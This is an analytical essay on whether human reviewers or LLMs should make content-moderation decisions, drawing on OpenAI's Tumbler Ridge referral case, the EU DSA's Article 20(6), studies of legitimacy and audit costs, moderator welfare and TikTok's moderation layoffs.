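OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI itself decides whether to report a user to the police for threats of violence.

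### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-known decision of this kind came in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a February letter to Canada's minister for AI. After software flagged the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a referral.

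According to the Wall Street Journal, some of the OpenAI employees who debated the case saw the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations as a sign of real-world violence and urged managers to alert the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

The attack on 10 February 2026 killed eight people, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. The attacker also injured about 25 others and then committed suicide, according to police allegations in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's only step before the attack had been to ban the attacker's ChatGPT account. It contacted the police afterwards and, once they had named the attacker, discovered that the same person had used a second account, despite a system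 meant to catch banned users who return.

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before the company would consider a referral. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses to flag possible violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

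OpenAI began revising these criteria "several months" before the letter. If it finished before 10 February, rechecking accounts that had narrowly missed the old threshold might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. A company that loosens a rule like this should also apply the new version to recent borderline cases.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also announced a Community Safety Report, and Rijo expects the first in early 2027 (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell what effect the new criteria had.

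#### What the case shows about human judgement

The reviewers recognised that the account was dangerous enough to ban, although the case is often treated as a failure of human judgement. They or their managers decided against telling the police, and OpenAI's threshold for doing so was high. If O'Leary is right that the new criteria would lead to a referral, the same reviewers could have reached the opposite decision under a different rule. The two moderators who removed the "drop dead" reply to Japan's prime minister were in a similar position. If the Wall Street Journal's account is correct, some employees judged the risk well but lacked the authority to act on it.

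O'Leary's claim is also open to hindsight bias, because OpenAI knew about the attack when it reconsidered the account, and it is easy to find a credible threat in a conversation after the threat has come true. The public can't check whether the conversations contained one. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) covers a Mother Jones article describing what the magazine says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but the magazine did not disclose its sources.

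The largest gap is the number of similar accounts that came to nothing. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. These invented figures compare a strict and a loose rule for referrals:

| | Future attackers referred | Other users referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 3 of 5 | 100 of 9,995 | 2 |
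| Loose rule | 4 of 5 | 500 of 9,995 | 1 |

Under the loose rule, reviewers catch one more attacker and refer 400 more people to the police who would not have attacked anyone. That may be worthwhile if an officer makes a phone call, but much less so if armed police go to a novelist's home. Under either rule, the public will hear about the attackers the reviewers missed and almost nothing about the thousands of people they rightly left alone. The 500 referrals should not all be counted as mistakes, since a serious threat can deserve a visit even if the person would never have acted on it.

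The case also doesn't show whether a model would have decided better. The software flagged the account, but flagging a conversation for review is much easier to justify than calling the police. A fair test would mix the June conversations with those of similar users who never hurt anyone, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask both threat-assessment experts and a current LLM which users they would refer to the police. OpenAI has the records to do this, but a test with one attacker among hundreds of users would provide little evidence of how often the experts or the model miss a real threat.

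### How this differs from platform moderation

Anyone who sees a threatening post on Instagram can report it. A ChatGPT conversation usually has no other readers, so if the software misses a threat, the intended victim can't report it. False alarms are also hard to detect. A banned user can object, but someone whose conversation led to a police referral may never learn that a reviewer made the decision. Appeals would therefore be an even poorer guide to mistakes in reviewing chatbot conversations than they are on social media.

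Human review also intrudes on privacy when the content is a chatbot conversation rather than a public post, because people tell chatbots things they haven't told their families. Sending more conversations to reviewers might prevent some mistakes, but strangers would also read more private disclosures by harmless people.

The harms are also rarer and more severe than most of what moderators see. OpenAI's October 2025 post compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Reviewers are valuable at that stage because they can clear most of the false alarms. But after clearing hundreds in a row, a reviewer may start to expect the next one to be false.

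#### Subjects that need specialists

Some subjects require knowledge that ordinary reviewers don't have. A lay reviewer who reads a chatbot's answer about growing a virus can't tell whether it repeats a textbook, contains an error that makes it useless or supplies the step a would-be attacker was missing. They would have to judge it by its tone, much as the graders in *Safer or Luckier?* went by an apology. They might flag a student's question because it names a frightening disease, or pass a dangerous one because it reads like routine laboratory work.

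Adding a lay reviewer to decisions about borderline biology content could easily make them worse. A current LLM probably knows far more biology than the reviewer does, so most of the reviewer's overrides would replace a better-informed answer with a guess. A virologist could catch mistakes the model makes, but virologists are scarce and expensive. It makes more sense for them to write the criteria, check a sample of the model's decisions (including ones it made confidently) and handle the few cases that could do the most harm.

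A specialist in one part of the problem may be a lay reviewer in another. A virologist can judge what an answer would enable someone to do but has no special ability to tell whether the user is a student or a terrorist. A threat-assessment expert may be better at judging intent but unable to follow the science. A developer may need both to review a borderline conversation about a pathogen, and would have to decide beforehand what to do if the virologist considers the answer dangerous but the threat-assessment expert considers the user harmless.

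## Reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy

A platform's model might make fewer mistakes than any reviewer the platform could afford, even on borderline posts. There would still be four arguments for keeping people in the process: someone must answer for the decision, the people it affects deserve a hearing and an explanation, people notice new harms and faulty rules, and models need fresh human judgements to learn from. The last two concern long-term accuracy, but none of the four requires a person to be more accurate than the model on current posts.

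### Someone to answer for the decision

Anyone who removes a post or bans an account is using power, and should have to explain the decision and face consequences for misusing that power. A model can write an explanation, but nobody can fire it, sue it or question it in parliament. If a journalist loses an account during an election and everyone at the company blames the system, the journalist has nobody to hold responsible.

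The company is arguably responsible whether or not a person reviews its decisions. *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Griffin and Stallman, Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that EU law already regulates platforms' liability for moderation decisions, so accountability is a weak reason to add a reviewer. Adding one could even weaken accountability. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies let agencies and software vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the low-level staff who use it. A contractor who approves 1,500 decisions in a shift would be easy to blame despite having very little control.

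Company liability, however, rarely corrects individual decisions, because hardly anyone will sue over a deleted joke. The company therefore needs people who can change those decisions and people who can change or suspend the model. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some employees reportedly wanted to alert the police but lacked the authority. Adding reviewers without that authority would not have made anyone more accountable. The argument therefore supports giving named people power over the system, but not having a person look at every post.

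### Reviewers who decide and reviewers who only approve

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stress that officials may use their own discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely. Green identifies three conditions in those seven: the reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its recommendation.

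A moderator who has 15 seconds to decide, cannot see the thread and has a manager who questions every override meets none of these conditions. A moderator who has ten minutes, the author's explanation and the power to restore the post meets at least two. A company could describe the work of both as "human review" in a transparency report.

Green doubts that giving people real authority to override an algorithm helps much. American judges can ignore risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They have often overridden recommendations to release, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania did better and overrode many of their algorithm's errors.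 Moderators may also have an easier job than judges, since they can read the post they are judging, while a judge has to guess what a defendant will do.

Green wants agencies, instead of relying on individual reviewers, to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A platform could do something similar by publishing how often its reviewers correct the model's mistakes and how often they overturn its good decisions.

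### A hearing and reasons

Courts let people speak before ruling against them, even when the evidence looks overwhelming. Many people think users who lose a post or an account similarly deserve a chance to explain themselves to someone who might be persuaded, and then an explanation of the result. On this view, the hearing matters even if it rarely changes the outcome.

Griffin and Stallman don't believe human review serves anyone's dignity in the form platforms usually offer, where "some poorly paid and treated worker" on another continent glances at a post. An LLM could read a user's long explanation in seconds, ask a follow-up question and reply in the user's own language, which is more of a hearing than most users now get from human reviewers.

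But a conversation with an LLM is not much of a hearing if the LLM can only restate the rule. Someone or something in the process must be able to decide that the rule shouldn't apply in a particular case. A platform could let a model make such exceptions, but it would have good reason to hesitate, because users would soon share the stories that worked. Griffin and Stallman themselves accept the case for a person when the stakes are high. They suggest that anyone about to lose all access to a platform should generally be able to talk to a human representative, perhaps with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts.

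### What Article 20(6) requires

The EU has written a limited form of this argument into law. Under Article 20 of the DSA, users can complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, including decisions to leave reported content up. The platform must reply with a reasoned decision and mention other ways to challenge it. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise these decisions and doesn't let platforms leave them entirely to automated systems.

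The requirement for human supervision in Article 20(6) of the DSA applies only to complaints. The DSA doesn't require a person to take part in the first decision, so a model may remove a post by itself, although the platform must tell the author if it used automated means. The article also doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a complaint, what makes staff qualified, or how closely they must supervise.

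| How the platform handles complaints | Does this satisfy Article 20(6)? |
|---|---|
| A model decides and nobody supervises it | No |
| A model decides, and qualified staff oversee it and check samples | Disputed |
| A model recommends, and a qualified person approves within seconds | Probably, on a literal reading |
| A qualified person considers and decides each complaint | Yes |

Griffin and Stallman argue that the second arrangement is legal. Recital 58, part of the DSA's introductory text, calls for human review of complaint-handling *systems*, not of each complaint. They also think it would work better, because experts who study a representative sample can find the causes of mistakes, while overworked reviewers will mostly approve the software's decisions.

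Their practical argument is stronger than their legal one. Recitals help to interpret a law but don't override its articles, and Article 20(6) refers to "decisions". If a model settles a million complaints and staff check 1,000 of them, the other 999,000 decisions seem to have been fully automated. The third arrangement fits the wording better but may protect users less.

The campaign group EFF recommends that human moderators promptly decide all appeals over wrongful removals, and that automation should help moderators instead of replacing them (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*).

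### Whether people accept the decision

If users care about being heard by a person, they should regard human decisions as more legitimate. Pan et al. tested this with 93 US Facebook users. From 58 posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, violence or misinformation, the researchers picked nine that had strongly divided earlier participants. Each user saw four of these posts, each with a randomly assigned decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers also randomly described the decision-maker as a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Any difference between the four decision-makers therefore came from how they were described, not from the quality of their decisions.

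Users rated each process on questions such as whether they trusted it, giving a score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Contractors and algorithms showed no statistically clear difference. Whether users agreed with the decision mattered much more, shifting the score by up to about 7.4 points.

At the end, the users compared the four processes directly. Some named more than one.

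| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the users considered the algorithm the most impartial, but many worried that it would miss nuance. They had little faith in contractors and often suspected them of following their own agenda or the platform's. Judging by these answers, a platform would lose little legitimacy by replacing contractors with software, but might lose a lot by removing its experts.

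The study was small and predates ChatGPT, so participants probably took "algorithm" to mean something cruder than a current LLM. They were also bystanders, and someone who has just lost an account may care more about being heard. A 2025 survey of 3,000 Americans on misleading content, by Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, also found that people preferred expert panels to algorithms and to basic juries of ordinary people. But respondents considered the best-designed juries, with features such as more members, a balanced membership and discussion, about as legitimate as the experts. Neither study found much enthusiasm for the kind of reviewer that platforms have mostly employed.

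### Huang's case for judging by legitimacy

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers rely too much on accuracy when they evaluate LLM moderators. Accuracy, speed and transparency are good tests in easy cases. In hard cases people disagree about the right answer, so Huang would instead check whether decisions come with good reasons and whether users can take part in the process.

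Huang gives four reasons why a case can be hard. First, the context may be missing. "Cheesehead" is an affectionate name for a fan of an American football team, but a Dutch reader may take it as a slur. Second, a rule may be vague, as when Meta banned "support" for dangerous people without explaining what counted. Third, two rules may conflict, as they did over the news photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Fourth, a rule may defeat its own purpose. Facebook once removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board found the removal consistent with Facebook's rules but not with its values.

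Huang compares this with the US Supreme Court, where at least one judge dissented in 26 of 43 free speech cases over 20 years. People can accept a ruling without thinking it correct if the judges heard both sides and explained their decision.

By the ratings in Huang's framework, a platform would lose nothing in hard cases by replacing its ordinary reviewers with an LLM. On the two tests for hard cases, Huang rates both LLMs and ordinary reviewers "medium" at giving reasons and "high" at letting users participate. Experts are rated "superior" at giving reasons and "medium" at letting users participate. These ratings are Huang's own judgements, not measurements.

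Huang nevertheless wants LLMs mainly to assist people, by picking out hard cases, finding background information, drafting explanations and talking to users. Drafting explanations is risky because the user may receive reasons that nobody acted on, for example when a moderator removes a post after 15 seconds and an LLM then writes a persuasive explanation. Huang accepts that a convincing but misleading explanation does not justify a decision. A platform could reduce the problem by making the moderator record a reason first and having the LLM explain only that reason.

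The experiment by Pan et al. also raises doubt about Huang's claim that the losing side cares mainly about the process. Whether people agreed with the outcome mattered about four times as much as whether an algorithm or an expert panel made the decision. A fair process might still build trust over years, which a survey about four decisions couldn't detect.

### New harms and faulty rules

Reviewers read posts that the rule writers never imagined. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same odd emoji under photographs of Jewish users may realise that it is a new insult, and one who has to remove a harmless post may complain that the rule is foolish. A model asked only whether a post breaks a rule will answer even if the rule makes no sense.

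In practice, moderators with quotas have little chance to do this either. The problem with Meta's rule on threats in the "drop dead" case came to light only after the Oversight Board took up the case. A platform could also have an LLM flag strange results. Because the LLM can read every post, it might detect a new phrase sooner than reviewers who each see a few examples.

Someone would still have to decide whether the new phrase is harmful enough to ban, which is partly a choice about what the platform should allow. Griffin and Stallman add that expert staff can recognise which content matters most at a given moment, such as false vaccine claims in a pandemic, and direct people and computing power to it.

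Checking random samples is a poor way to discover rare harms. If a new kind of abuse appears in one post out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 posts has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 30,000 posts. User reports, appeals and moderators who know a community well are more likely to find the abuse, provided that someone with authority listens to them. This is a reason to have a few specialists who are free to follow up anything odd.

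### Fresh human judgements for training and audits

Models learn from past human decisions, and platforms use new human decisions to check the models. Old labels become less useful as language changes. A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by EFF, found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. This was partly because companies had hired too few speakers of these languages and partly because the languages had shifted.

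Human review may not require many people. A platform can change an LLM's instructions without relabelling thousands of examples. Griffin and Stallman note that developers increasingly rely on small amounts of carefully prepared data, and would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid workforce themselves.

The number of judgements needed for an audit is easy to estimate. To measure an error rate *e* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a platform needs a random sample of about

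*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*²

To measure an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, a platform needs to review about 1,800 posts. Separate results for 50 languages and ten types of rule would require about 900,000. If three people each spent five minutes on every post, an annual audit would take around 130 full-time reviewers, far fewer than the 15,000 moderators Griffin and Stallman say Facebook alone had worldwide.

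The people who check a model's decisions would be hard to replace with another model, since a model with the same blind spots would approve the first one's mistakes. They would also need experience. Meta checks new systems against its most experienced reviewers, most of whom presumably learned by moderating ordinary posts. A platform that abolishes junior moderation jobs would have to train its future experts in some other way.

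### The case against human review

Moderation can harm the people who do it. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, describes seeing terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators over the job's effects on their mental health. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were involved in a legal case, so we can't infer from this number how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

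This is a strong argument for letting models handle gruesome posts that clearly break the rules. It is weaker for borderline posts, many of which are jokes, insults or political exaggeration, though a reviewer may also have to read suicidal messages or credible threats. Automation also moves some of the harm to other workers. EFF points out that people who label material to train the models face a similar strain. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds that many of the people who trained these models, and who often suffered for it, now seem likely to lose their jobs to them.

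Moderators are often poorly paid, and some outsourced moderators earn as little as $1.80 an hour. In Barcelona, a contractor that moderated for Meta laid off 2,062 workers in 2025. More than half had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A union calls the layoffs retaliation, but the contractor said its contract with Meta had ended. Low pay is as much a reason to treat moderators better as to replace them, though better pay makes review more expensive.

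Human review already cost about 17 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash in the video comparison by Levi and colleagues. The cost of a proper hearing depends mostly on how long it lasts. The table assumes that people review all 165 million appeals from the DSA's first two years, and that each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year and costs €20 an hour.

| Time per appeal | Full-time reviewers | Cost per year |
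|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 270 | €9 million |
| 10 minutes | 8,100 | €275 million |

Even the larger sum doesn't seem impossible when spread across all the platforms, although more people might appeal if they expected a real hearing. But most of these appeals presumably concern minor decisions, and €275 million would probably do more good if platforms spent it on the serious ones.

Delay is a stronger argument against human review before the first decision than against human review of appeals. A death threat can spread while it waits for a reviewer. A model can remove it immediately and a person can check the decision later, although restoring a wrongly removed topical joke does little good once the topic has passed.

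### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has gone further than most platforms in acting on these arguments. In August 2025, it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It cut trust and safety jobs again in 2026, in Singapore and reportedly in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In Dublin, about 300 workers were to leave overall despite 320 new posts, as The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported in August. The company announced more layoffs there within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

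TikTok has described moderator layoffs as part of its move to AI moderation, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports. *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the restructuring would also create new roles. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes platforms moving some of the work to other places as well as automating it, so AI isn't the whole explanation for the layoffs.

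TikTok also points out that automated systems made more than 97% of its 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. Up to 5.6 million removals in those three months were therefore not automated. The 97% figure also excludes videos that a person checked and decided to keep, and those decisions would often reflect a reviewer's judgement about borderline content.

Ouazar says that moderators "protect the public" from what the software misses. Some of the dismissed London moderators have taken legal action, and their union, the Communication Workers Union, complained that TikTok had announced the cuts shortly before a vote on union recognition. The dispute is therefore partly about workers' rights, and a court could rule for the moderators without deciding whether they judged videos better than the AI that replaced them.

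### The Oversight Board on LLMs

In October 2026, the Oversight Board began research for a report on how companies should use LLMs in moderation, and asked the public for comments. It has not published its conclusions, but it says LLMs could prevent wrongful removals, explain decisions better, catch violations on a scale that classifiers and people can't match, spare reviewers some psychological harm and improve moderation in languages with few resources. It also says LLMs can be biased, invent things, and misunderstand sarcasm, humour and coded language, and it questions whether platforms can trust them to protect human rights in a crisis.

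An LLM that writes clearer explanations can also invent a reason, and the user may be unable to tell. The Board had already called for data and independent oversight, and is now seeking views on when LLMs should pass a case to a person. It has not asked for a person to decide every hard case. Its report may contain evidence that outside researchers have lacked, because it has had confidential early access to Meta's system.
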